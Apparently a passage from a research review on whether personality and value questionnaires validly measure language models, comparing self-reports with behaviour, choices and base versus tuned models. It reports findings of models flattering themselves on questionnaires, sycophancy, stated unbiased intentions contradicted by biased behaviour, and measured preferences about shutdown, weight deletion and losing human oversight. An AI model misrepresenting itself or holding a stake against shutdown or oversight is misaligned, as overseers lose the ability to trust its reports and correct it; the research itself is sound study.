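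The models' self-report scores nevertheless correlated only 0.09 on average with human ratings of how the same models replied. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, self-reports correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. With 25 models, that difference is only just statistically significant, but it is a reason for caution when language models do the scoring.

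Replacing human traits with ones that suit models produces a clean, repeatable structure, which human questionnaires often fail to do. But that structure could come from how models describe themselves, and Contreras's results suggest that it mostly does. The case for this approach would be much stronger if researchers found the same factors in models' choices, without relying on self-descriptions or on another model to interpret the answers.

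### Which results carry information

The close match from personas is the most striking result, but it is the weakest evidence about dispositions because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is still good evidence of understanding. If a current model couldn't produce the circle after a prompt had named the values, it probably couldn't simulate people with those values either.

When each item is asked in a separate call, a model's failure to match the human structure across repeated runs gives almost no information about whether its answers are valid measurements. It gives only a little when the model can see its earlier answers. So results like Münker's shouldn't count as separate evidence against treating the answers as measurements.

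The failures in comparisons between models matter more. If human traits drove the answers of default assistants and the assistants differed in those traits, answers to ordinary and reversed items should have moved in opposite directions from one assistant to another, but they didn't. This is fairly strong evidence against using such scores to compare models' personalities, but weaker evidence about whether any particular model has a disposition, since a biased questionnaire could hide a real one.

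A match across models, with each model treated as one respondent, would be the hardest to dismiss, because no prompt would have supplied the differences between respondents. But it could arise if developers trained some models more heavily than others to sound caring and modest. Models that rated benevolence higher would then rate power lower, the same pattern found in people, whether or not the training had changed what the models do.

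## Whether different measures of the same trait agree

If training has only taught a model to sound caring, its questionnaire ratings should not match what it writes or chooses. Comparing the two tests convergent validity with methods that differ from each other much more than two questionnaires do.

### Ratings compared with replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues gave eight open models two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, with 40 and 21 items, which rank ten values by importance. They compared the models' ratings with the replies the models were likely to give to real questions.

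The replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 questions that people had sent to chatbots, an advice column or an internet forum. Each question has five possible replies. Value Portrait asked 681 people how similar the replies were to their own thinking. It labelled a reply with a value if people who scored higher on that value tended to find the reply more similar to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30).

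Song and colleagues scored the models on prepared replies rather than ones the models wrote. They used the probabilities each model gives to successive words to calculate how likely it was to produce each reply. A two-word reply whose words had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 would have a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. To score a value, they averaged the log-probabilities of the replies labelled with it, first within each question and then across questions. They did the same for the Big Five. The table shows the average rank correlations between the resulting profiles.

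| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

When ten values are ranked twice, a rank correlation of 0.74 means that a value's two positions typically differ by about two places. At 0.31 the typical difference is 3.4 places, and for unrelated rankings it is 4.1. The correlation between replies and the 40-item questionnaire differed a lot between models, with 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the ratings, so a developer who relies on low power ratings could underestimate how high power ranks in the replies.

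The low correlations could mean that the questionnaires are invalid or that the reply scores are noisy. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item measures accounted for 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% for randomly assigned labels. For the replies, the value expressed accounted for about 4% of the variation, no more than random labels would. Evidently, the probabilities a model assigned to replies expressing the same value had little in common. Averages of those probabilities would correlate weakly even with a perfectly valid questionnaire.

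Much of the noise could come from phrasing and length, because a long reply has a low probability whatever it recommends. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per word fragment, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained. They also checked that the prepared replies weren't too unnatural for the models by ranking each question's five prepared replies together with ten the model had written. The most probable prepared reply had a median rank of fourth out of 15.

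In their other check, they worked out the links between replies and values from four-fifths of the human raters, then tested those links on the remaining fifth. These people identified more with the replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, so the questionnaires and the replies agree to some extent in humans. The labels also explained 8.4% of the variation in people's average ratings of the replies, against 2.3% by chance.

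This makes the models' result more informative, but the people and the models weren't measured in quite the same way. The people rated the replies, which is another form of self-report, whereas the models' scores came from their probability of writing them. If the models had also rated how well each reply expressed their views, the researchers could have seen whether the disagreement came from the difference between rating and writing or from the difference between the two sets of texts.

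### Items that hide what they measure

Song and colleagues suspected that the models' consistent ratings depended on recognising what each item was about. They rewrote every item in the 40-item values questionnaire and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to remove obvious clues. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say.

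In the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. The share expected by chance is 9%. In the values questionnaire, the share fell less, from 53% to 43%, and in only five of the eight models. Average agreement between ratings and replies rose slightly for both questionnaires, as expected if the original wording had distorted the ratings.

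Rewriting the items was a weaker test for values than for personality. The models' ability to recognise which value an item measured fell only from 0.70 to 0.63 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.85 to 0.68 for the Big Five. Most of the values were still recognisable, so the remaining consistency could come from a disposition or from clues left in the wording. The Big Five result is clearer evidence that wording contributes to consistency, though it doesn't show that wording is the only source.

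The researchers also instructed seven of the models to answer as people of a certain age, gender, education or political orientation. They then compared the resulting changes in the value profile with real group differences in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. The personas changed the probabilities of the replies, but not in the way real groups differ.

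The questionnaire changes were also more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of values in each profile. A model that answers as a young person seems to exaggerate what is typical of young people. Little of that exaggerated character appears in the probabilities when the model then continues a conversation. These personas therefore look more like knowledge about groups than like simulated people whose values affect what they write.

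### Tasks borrowed from psychology

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared ratings with behaviour in 12 tuned models. The ratings covered the Big Five and self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. The tasks measured:

- risk-taking, by how many of 32 cards a model turned over when some cards carried penalties;
- social bias, by whether it paired names from different groups with good or bad words;
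- honesty, by whether its confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review;
- sycophancy, by whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

Research on people predicts the direction of most links between a trait and a task. In the models, about 24% of the links were statistically significant, much more than the 5% expected by chance, so ratings and behaviour were sometimes related. But only 52% of the significant links were in the expected direction, when guessing would give 50%, so a developer couldn't have known the direction in advance. For Qwen 3 235B, 82% of all links, significant or not, were in the expected direction, and it was the only model whose result was clearly above chance.

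The design made a positive result unlikely. For each model, the variation in ratings came from 27 runs with different default instructions, temperature settings and random seeds, so a model with a stable disposition would have shown little variation to correlate with anything else. Big Five traits are also only weak predictors of specific behaviour in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. With 27 independent runs, a true correlation of that size would be statistically significant only about 17% of the time.

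In another experiment, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues avoided the lack of variation by using persona prompts to change the personality. An agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had only a small and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A self-regulated persona raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking. These results are harder to explain by a lack of variation, because the prompts changed the self-ratings substantially.

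### Sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral beliefs. They then gave the models tasks closer to everyday use: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to large American cities, and giving advice on moral dilemmas.

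The questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (correlation 0.47), and models that put more weight on authority agreed more with the idea that women need men's protection (0.43). But the questionnaire scores correlated only weakly or negatively with the models' behaviour on tasks. Method effects would produce this pattern, because the three questionnaires share a rating format that the tasks don't use.

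The tasks probably cause some of the mismatch. For the letters, Jung and colleagues counted words from lists associated with men or women and scored each model for stereotyping, with 1 meaning no difference. The 16 models they could score all fell between 1.42 and 1.75, and repeated runs of the same model often differed by about 0.1, so the order of the models is uncertain. One list of stereotypically female words also includes "him" and "her" but not "his". The pronoun in "her work" therefore makes a letter about a woman count as more stereotyped, but the pronoun in "his work" doesn't affect the score of a letter about a man.

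The housing task partly measured knowledge. Its score is the difference in average quality between the neighbourhoods recommended to white users and those recommended to Black users, based on income, unemployment and similar statistics. The difference was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. A very small model may treat the two groups alike because it doesn't know which neighbourhoods are wealthy. Larger models also tended to have lower racism scores on the questionnaire, which could produce a negative correlation between the two scores across models even if each model's ratings were unrelated to its recommendations.

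Even so, several models that rejected racist statements on a questionnaire recommended better neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. Their low questionnaire scores were therefore poor evidence that they would treat users equally.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad personality questions may be the wrong ones for predicting behaviour. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps little in predicting whether they will go running on Saturday, and asking whether they intend to run is more useful. The theory of planned behaviour, a standard psychological account of how intentions lead to actions, relies on specific questions like this. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

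Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, applied this approach to 11 models and four of the behaviours from *The Personality Illusion*. One item for the card game is about intending "to flip cards carefully". They tested each model under 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire version, then correlated its answers with its behaviour across those combinations.

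When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 without the implicit bias task and 0.25 with it. Big Five ratings correlated at most 0.07 with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking under the same conditions. The correlations for the specific questions were therefore about as large as those found in people, although they describe differences between runs of one model rather than differences between people.

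Agreement within a conversation could come from the model following its earlier answers. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by moving the task to a new conversation with the same temperature, seed and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). The last two columns of the table show how well the ratings in one arrangement predicted the ratings in the other, and the same for behaviour.

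| Behaviour | Ratings and behaviour, same conversation | Ratings and behaviour, new conversation | Ratings, repeated | Behaviour, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Most of the correlation remained for honesty, but none remained for sycophancy. The models described their intentions fairly consistently in both arrangements (0.59), but their actual sycophancy with the questionnaire in view was unrelated to their sycophancy without it, so there was no stable behaviour for the ratings to predict.

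### Priming or a common cause

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model's ratings and behaviour may agree. The first is priming, where the questionnaire influences the behaviour because it is still in the conversation. A model that has just rated a cautious strategy highly may play cautiously because the text it is continuing describes caution. The second is a common cause, where something that lasts beyond the conversation affects both the ratings and the behaviour.

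A simple model separates their contributions. Suppose that a lasting state *D* affects the rating with strength *a* and the behaviour with strength *b*, and that priming adds an effect *p* from the questionnaire. If all the variables are standardised and nothing else links them, the expected correlations are:

- *ab* + *p* in the same conversation;
- *ab* in a new one.

The difference estimates *p*, provided that the reset doesn't alter *a* or *b*. For honesty, the common part is 0.53 and priming adds 0.14. For sycophancy, priming accounts for slightly more than the whole 0.47, because the correlation after the reset is just below zero. Safety tests should therefore ask for the self-report and observe the behaviour in separate conversations, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend, since deployed models rarely have a questionnaire about the task in their context.

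Even if ratings and behaviour have a common cause, that cause may not be a disposition. Both conversations used the same system prompt and temperature, which could have affected both measures. For example, a system prompt that makes a model more tentative might change both its stated attitude to expressing confidence and the confidence it expresses. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary these settings independently between the two conversations and see whether differences between models persist.

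The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across the four behaviours after the reset (0.65 and 0.66). Qwen 3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The same model had the best result in *The Personality Illusion*, which put ratings and tasks in separate conversations. Its success with one questionnaire therefore did not carry over to another.

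Personas didn't restore the link. When the models answered as 30 different personas, their self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but none of the nine models that had failed after the reset now passed. For honesty, the average correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A persona can evidently make a model's self-reports more consistent without making them more accurate.

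### When ratings predict the opposite

On implicit bias, a model gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias. The correlation was −0.59 when both measures came from the same conversation and −0.66 when the conversation was reset between them, so priming can't explain it. The amount of bias was also almost perfectly repeatable (0.98).

Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias and fail. In people, stated attitudes and implicit associations usually correlate weakly and positively, at about 0.15 to 0.25, though the correlation can turn negative when people are strongly motivated to suppress a bias. The researchers attribute both the models' stated intention and their stereotyped associations to training. Text written by people contains many stereotypes, and later safety training may teach a model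 to reject them in words without removing the associations.

An inverse correlation is still informative to someone who knows about it in advance, but a developer who took these ratings at face value would be more misled than one who had no ratings. The 41 of 77 results that Kocielnik and colleagues report as both significant and in the expected direction include the negative correlations for implicit bias, which they count as agreeing with theory. That is reasonable for testing whether ratings and behaviour are connected, but a rating that falls as the trait rises doesn't validly measure it.

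### Preferences that hang together

Researchers can also ask a model to choose between options, which avoids rating scales. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, then used the choices to score how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, according to the summary of the findings in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026).

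Coherence here means that the choices fit a single ranking. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a cycle in its preferences. If it chose at random, a quarter of the sets of three options would form cycles. Cycles are rare when a stable ranking produces the choices, but that ranking could belong to a character the model plays, or consist of learned judgements about which outcome sounds better. So coherence is closer to a questionnaire's internal consistency than to agreement between methods.

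Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then start or complete them. Coherence again rose with capability when the options were questions to answer. For work tasks from real occupations, the trend became weak and non-significant after the researchers removed models that strongly favoured options in a particular position.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results are hard to explain by recall or a tendency to please, because they don match any obviously approved answer. When offered a short and a long version of the same task, more capable models chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work that needed a similar amount of text. The models also strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, although a self-description as honest and helpful would suggest the opposite. However, a character based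 on human writing might also dislike tedium, and the researchers had no base models to test where the preference came from.

They also cite a study by Zhou and Ackerman that tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect. People will usually make some effort to get an outcome they strongly prefer. A preference that affects a model's choices between descriptions but not its effort may be a narrower disposition than what we usually call a preference.

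### Stated preferences and costly choices

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did. It found robust correlations, but only in some models, and their strength varied across conditions. According to Dataconomy (2025), the models explored a virtual environment whose rooms contained different topics, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 spent most of their time with the topics they had said they liked, even when the researchers added costs and rewards to draw them elsewhere.

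Making the model give something up to stay with a topic matters because it gives the model a reason to choose differently, which its preference must outweigh. Without that sacrifice, a stated liking for the topic and a choice of it could both follow from the same description. The sacrifice is still made inside a text environment, and a model could play a character who is willing to make it.

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a human wellbeing questionnaire, with items on purpose in life and self-acceptance. The models' answers generally changed when the researchers altered the prompt without changing its meaning. Asking models whether they liked a particular topic worked better than asking about a broad human trait, as in the comparison between planned behaviour and the Big Five.

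Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) report agreement among a wider set of measures in *AI Wellbeing* (not the philosophical work with the same main title). They study functional wellbeing, meaning how far a model behaves as though some experiences were good for it and others bad, and do not claim that current models are conscious. Their measures include self-ratings, choices between experiences, the emotional tone of replies and attempts to end a conversation. According to Fortune (2026), the work covered 56 models. The measures agreed more in larger models.

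Agreement between measures should rise with model size whether the answers are valid measurements or mimicry. Larger models might have more coherent dispositions, but they should also be better at working out how a contented or distressed character would rate itself, choose and write. The increase alone therefore barely favors either reading, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The level of agreement in large models is still evidence against explanations that apply only to ratings.

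An experiment with artificial inputs is more informative. Ren and colleagues searched for text and images that models would choose over other experiences, using only the models' choices to guide the search. The resulting inputs also raised the models' self-ratings and made their replies more positive. Recall can't easily explain this, because the inputs were newly created and the images looked like noise to people.

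However, the content of the inputs fits simulation well. One text describes warm sunlight, children laughing, the smell of fresh bread and soft grass under bare feet. These are pleasures for a person with a body. Representing such a person would lead a model to choose the scene, rate itself as happy in it and write cheerfully about it.

### How much depends on the method

Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) found much less coherence than Mazeika and colleagues did. They had models play a game in which earning the most points meant accepting a stated drawback. According to Hung (2026) in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, they found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and type of drawback, and none at all in 54.2%. The two studies used different models, outcomes and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement.

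Hung tested the same eight models on the same 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing human oversight, and changed only the method of prompting. Two methods used choices between pairs, two asked how much of an outcome a model would accept for points, and one asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. Methods of the same kind agreed closely, at 0.99 for the two based on pairs and 0.86 for the two based on points. The pair-based methods did not agree with the points-based ones, at −0.29 and 0.01 for the combinations Hung highlights.

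To measure the effect on differences between models, Hung divided the variation in scores into parts. One part (0.0279) consists of differences between models' preferences that stay the same across methods. Another (0.1963) consists of differences that change with the method. The share that depends on the method is then

0.1963 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 0.876.

In simulated data where every method measured the same preferences, this share averaged 0.278. Researchers can therefore infer little from one method's result about how a model differs from others under another method.

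The 87.6% does not mean that models have hardly any stable preferences. The calculation leaves out Claude, Llama and Hermes, which gave too many unusable answers, and the five remaining models had similar profiles. A preference that all five shared would not count as a difference between them. Such shared preferences accounted for 17.9% of all the variation, while differences between methods that applied to every model accounted for 29.7%. None of the five methods made a model carry out its choice or give something up for it, so the result also doesn't show how well choices would agree if models had to do either.

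Differences between models in their preference for keeping human oversight were reliable across the methods (0.894, where 1 is perfect). But Hung could not separate any stable differences between models from noise in their preferences about deleting a model's weights, reducing its computing power, leaving a distressing conversation or keeping memories between conversations. Each preference therefore needs its own check, even when the same model has passed a check on another.

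Small changes within a method can also alter a model's answers. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues cite *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which similarly found that models' apparent cultural values were unstable and depended on formatting. If an answer changes with the order of the options, its agreement with another measure may be due to chance.

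### What agreement can exclude

Suppose a model says it would leave control with its user, and then does so in new conversations where keeping control would make its task easier. Recalling a memorized answer or reacting to the question's wording would be a poor explanation for this consistency. So would choosing what the researchers would like, unless the model can tell which choice that is.

Simulation can produce agreement even after a reset, because a reset leaves the model's weights unchanged. If training has given the model one default character, that character will both answer the questionnaire and carry out the task, and its ratings and choices will agree as long as the model stays in character.

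The table repeats the invented pass rates given earlier for a choice test in which the approved option isn't obvious, and adds simulation. It covers 100 models, 20 for each source of human-like ratings.

| Source of the ratings | Pass rate | Models that pass | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 10% | 2 | 6% |
| Wording | 10% | 2 | 6% |
| Approval | 20% | 4 | 13% |
| Simulation | 60% | 12 | 38% |
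| Real disposition | 60% | 12 | 38% |

Passing the test raises the probability of a real disposition from 20% to 38%, because it makes recall, wording and approval less likely explanations. Passing more such tests could raise it towards 50% but never above, since a model simulating the disposition would pass just as often as one that has it.

The failures also don't count equally against every kind of disposition. If a model's sycophancy changes when a questionnaire is in view, the model may have no general tendency to agree or disagree with users, but it could still have a stable tendency to follow whatever approach the conversation has just described. Ratings of sycophancy would miss that tendency, although it would help predict the model's behavior.

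A consistent character may predict a model's behavior in ordinary use as well as a disposition of the whole system would. The distinction matters when something changes the character. Even if ratings and choices agreed in a thousand new conversations with the default assistant, a prompt that reads like the opening of a story about embezzlement might still produce a different character with different choices. To find out how far the agreement extends, researchers would have to include such prompts in the comparison or change the model's internal states directly.

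## What base and tuned models show

Tuning permanently changes a model's default character, while a prompt can change its character for one conversation. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show which parts of the human pattern come from predicting text and which depend on later training.

### Four possible outcomes

The human pattern could appear in the base model, the tuned model, both or neither. Each result has an explanation under either reading.

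| Human pattern found in | Measurement reading | Mimicry reading |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | Tuning weakened human-like dispositions | Tuning replaced imitation of many people with one narrow character |
| Tuned model only | Tuning created the dispositions or brought them out | Tuning taught the model to use the scale and describe itself consistently |
| Both | Dispositions formed in pretraining and survived | Knowledge of how answers go together formed in pretraining and survived |
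| Neither | The dispositions are missing, or the questionnaire can't detect them | The model hasn't learned the pattern, or can't handle the format |

Comparing a base model with its tuned version cannot rule out either valid measurement or mimicry, but some results favour one over the other. Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, so if the base model already shows the human-like pattern, a model can produce that pattern without any training in how to act. This makes mimicry a more plausible explanation of the tuned model's answers too.

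A pattern found only in the tuned model is better evidence for valid measurement, provided that the base model could have shown the pattern. This is often doubtful, because many base models can't use a rating scale reliably, and a base model has no default character whose traits a questionnaire could measure.

### Predicting what people do

In the largest comparison so far, base models were more human-like than tuned ones. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, who gave about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed E if a compound was a real English word and R if it wasn't. One participant pressed R for "seaplane", and a model that predicts people well has to allow for mistakes like this.

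The model reads a transcript up to a response and assigns a probability to what the person did next. The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Suppose 60% of people accept an offer. A model that puts acceptance at 60% scores 0.67 on average. A model that puts it at 95% averages 1.23, because it scores about 3 on every refusal. The best model in the study, the base version of Qwen 2.5 72B, averaged 1.557, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21%.

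Binz and colleagues expressed the loss of fit after tuning as Cohen's *d*, a difference in average scores divided by their standard deviation. It was 0.11 for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and 0.14 for reasoning training, which rewards correct answers reached step by step. Both values are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect, but the base model fit better in almost every direct comparison. The gap for instruction tuning also grew across four generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models kept improving.

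The tuned models also did worse when Binz and colleagues counted correct predictions, so their most probable answers must have changed as well as their certainty. Excessive certainty alone would worsen the score without changing how often a model is right. In the example, both models expect acceptance, so they would be right equally often. The losses were largest in language and reasoning tasks. In reasoning, people rely on shortcuts that reasoning training may remove from models.

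Tuning reduces the fit with human behavior in some tasks and improves it in others. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on people's decisions in games. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The tuned model's predictions correlated better in 57 of 71 comparisons for games played only once, and in 62 of 90 for choices between lotteries. In the first round of bargaining games, the tuned model did better in 61 comparisons and the base model in 32. From the second round, once people could react to how the other player had treated them, the tuned model did better in 4 and the base model in 82.

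If tuning had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse in all of these settings. Shapira and colleagues conclude that it changes which behaviour a model expresses, while the relevant knowledge survives. They use an idealised formula for training that rewards approved replies but penalises moving too far from the base model:

P<sub>tuned</sub>(reply) ∝ P<sub>base</sub>(reply) × exp(reward / *β*)

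Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model assigns a 60% probability to a player retaliating and 40% to the player forgiving. If forgiveness earns a reward of 1, retaliation earns 0 and *β* is 0.5, the tuned model gives forgiveness 83%. It still gives retaliation 17%, but this badly underestimates how often people retaliate. In bargaining and negotiation, base models still outperformed tuned models in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt explicitly asked the models to predict what a human would do.

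These experiments measure how well a model predicts other people's choices, which could differ from its own choices in the same game. A tuned model that predicts too much forgiveness might itself tend to forgive, or it might have learned that forgiving answers get approval.

The direction of the effect also depends on the training goal. Researchers trained the model Centaur further on an earlier, smaller collection of human experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks (*d* = 0.28). Training can therefore make a model better or worse at predicting people, but neither change shows whose dispositions, if anyone's, the model has.

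### Coherent answers to questionnaires

The advantage is reversed on questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, 18 models completed two Big Five questionnaires under 1,250 prompt variations, which combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale. Each item came in a separate prompt. The table shows the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait, averaged over the five traits. The last column gives the average size of the correlations between different traits, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

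| Model | Base, same trait | Tuned, same trait | Tuned, different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Internal consistency was also higher in the tuned model. Cronbach's alpha for the base version of PaLM 62B ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, while the tuned version's reliability averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, also concludes that the evidence for reliability and validity is stronger in larger and tuned models.

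The numbers support that conclusion if validity means agreement between questionnaires, but the last column is a reason for caution. The Big Five correlate only weakly in people, whereas different traits correlated at 0.40 or more in all of these tuned models except Mistral's. The two questionnaires therefore probably agree partly because something affects all the traits at once, such as a preference for high ratings or for flattering answers.

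The study also compared the Big Five scores with 11 other questionnaires. In the largest tuned version of PaLM, for example, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with the importance of achievement on Schwartz's PVQ-RR. The researchers suggest that tuned models do better on these comparisons for the same reasons they are better at following instructions and understanding language. That would explain the improvement without assuming that tuning gave the models a new personality, since answering consistently as a described person is a way of following instructions.

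### How both results can hold

Binz and colleagues measure how well a model predicts people's behavior, whereas the personality study measures how coherently a model answers as one respondent. A model can do well on either measure and poorly on the other.

One of the biographies describes someone who blogs about keeping a saltwater aquarium, is allergic to peanuts and hopes to own a ferret. These details are very weak evidence of whether the person is outgoing. A model that predicted people well would therefore give this person a nearly average extraversion rating, as it would for most of the other biographies. Its scores would vary mostly by chance, so its results on the two questionnaires would barely correlate. A model that treated aquarium owners as shy, and rated every item accordingly, would produce an excellent correlation but predict real aquarium owners badly.

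The prompts also contain different information. A Psych-201 transcript includes everything the participant has done so far, so a base model can pick up the person's habits from earlier responses. The personality study removed this source of consistency by asking about each item separately. Personal details are apparently a poor substitute for earlier responses. When Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, education and similar facts to the transcripts, the effect on prediction was between −0.02 and 0.02.

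The multiple-choice format probably causes part of the base models' failure on questionnaires. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to pick whichever answer was labeled "A", and tuned models did so about as much as base models. When averaged over different answer orders, the base models' choices were close to uniformly random. They were about as likely to answer yes as no when asked whether the person had given birth in the past year, although most people answer no. A model that knew this and understood the format would usually answer no.

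Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they weren't consistently closer to the census. Tuning clearly helped only among models with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to random answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Those models are old, but order effects have persisted. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, with both versions scored in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues found that base models are also sensitive to how a prompt ends. The models gave about 90% of their probability to valid decisions when the ending was structured, but below 10% when it was looser. When only the tuned model shows the human pattern on a questionnaire, the base model may simply have been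 unable to give valid answers.

### Answers that make a model look good

Once a model can use the scale, social desirability becomes a problem. This is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. People generally prefer one end of each Big Five trait, so someone who wants to look good will claim to be open, conscientious, outgoing, agreeable and calm.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models from 2023 and 2024 a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, depended heavily on batch size.

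| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

On average, the scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations, always in the flattering direction. A longer batch makes the test easier to recognise. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. A longer batch also lets a model keep its answers consistent with earlier ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because when the prompt named the test, GPT-4's answers to single items shifted about as much as they did in batches of five.

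GPT-4 had the same weights, and therefore the same lasting dispositions, if any, in both columns, so the shift must come from how the model presents itself in context. The left-hand column doesn't necessarily show its true personality, because a model with no view about itself could also answer near the midpoint. Reversing the wording of every item cut the shift to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree with statements may explain part of the shift but not all of it.

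This also helps to explain why Meyer and colleagues' estimates of models' traits clustered near the midpoint. They asked each item in a separate conversation, the condition in which GPT-4's answers were least skewed toward a flattering self-description. They add that the bias they measured can't easily be a common effect of tuning, because some models tended to give high ratings and others low ones. Social desirability is a different problem, because it depends on what an item says rather than on which end of the scale a model tends to choose.

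Salecha and colleagues had no base models, so they couldn't tell whether tuning causes socially desirable answers. Zierahn and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and compared some base models directly with their tuned versions. Tuning systematically moved scores towards socially desirable traits. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A general tendency to describe oneself favourably would produce this pattern, and it may also contribute to the single component that runs through 45 questionnaires in the study of 50 models.

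Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in Zierahn and colleagues' scores. This is a serious problem for anyone using the scores to choose between models, although the models could still share the traits.

Other work links tuning to flattering answers. In a later version of *The Personality Illusion* covering 18 models, Han and colleagues report that training makes self-reports more stable, consistent and socially desirable. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, in *LLMs and Personalities*, found that larger models gave more desirable and less variable answers when told to act as an assistant, but behaved unpredictably when playing more unusual characters. So the flattering profile seems tied more to the assistant character than to large models in general.

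One remedy is to make it harder for a model to present itself favorably. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a questionnaire that pairs statements about different traits that sound equally good. A model might have to choose between "I keep my promises" and "I make friends easily" (an invented pair). Across nine tuned models, instructions to make a good impression changed the scores less in this format than on a rating scale. The format still recovered the traits of personas that the researchers had assigned. This shows that it can detect a character described in the prompt, but there is no known correct answer to check its results against when it measures the assistant's own traits.

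### Tracing values and biases through training

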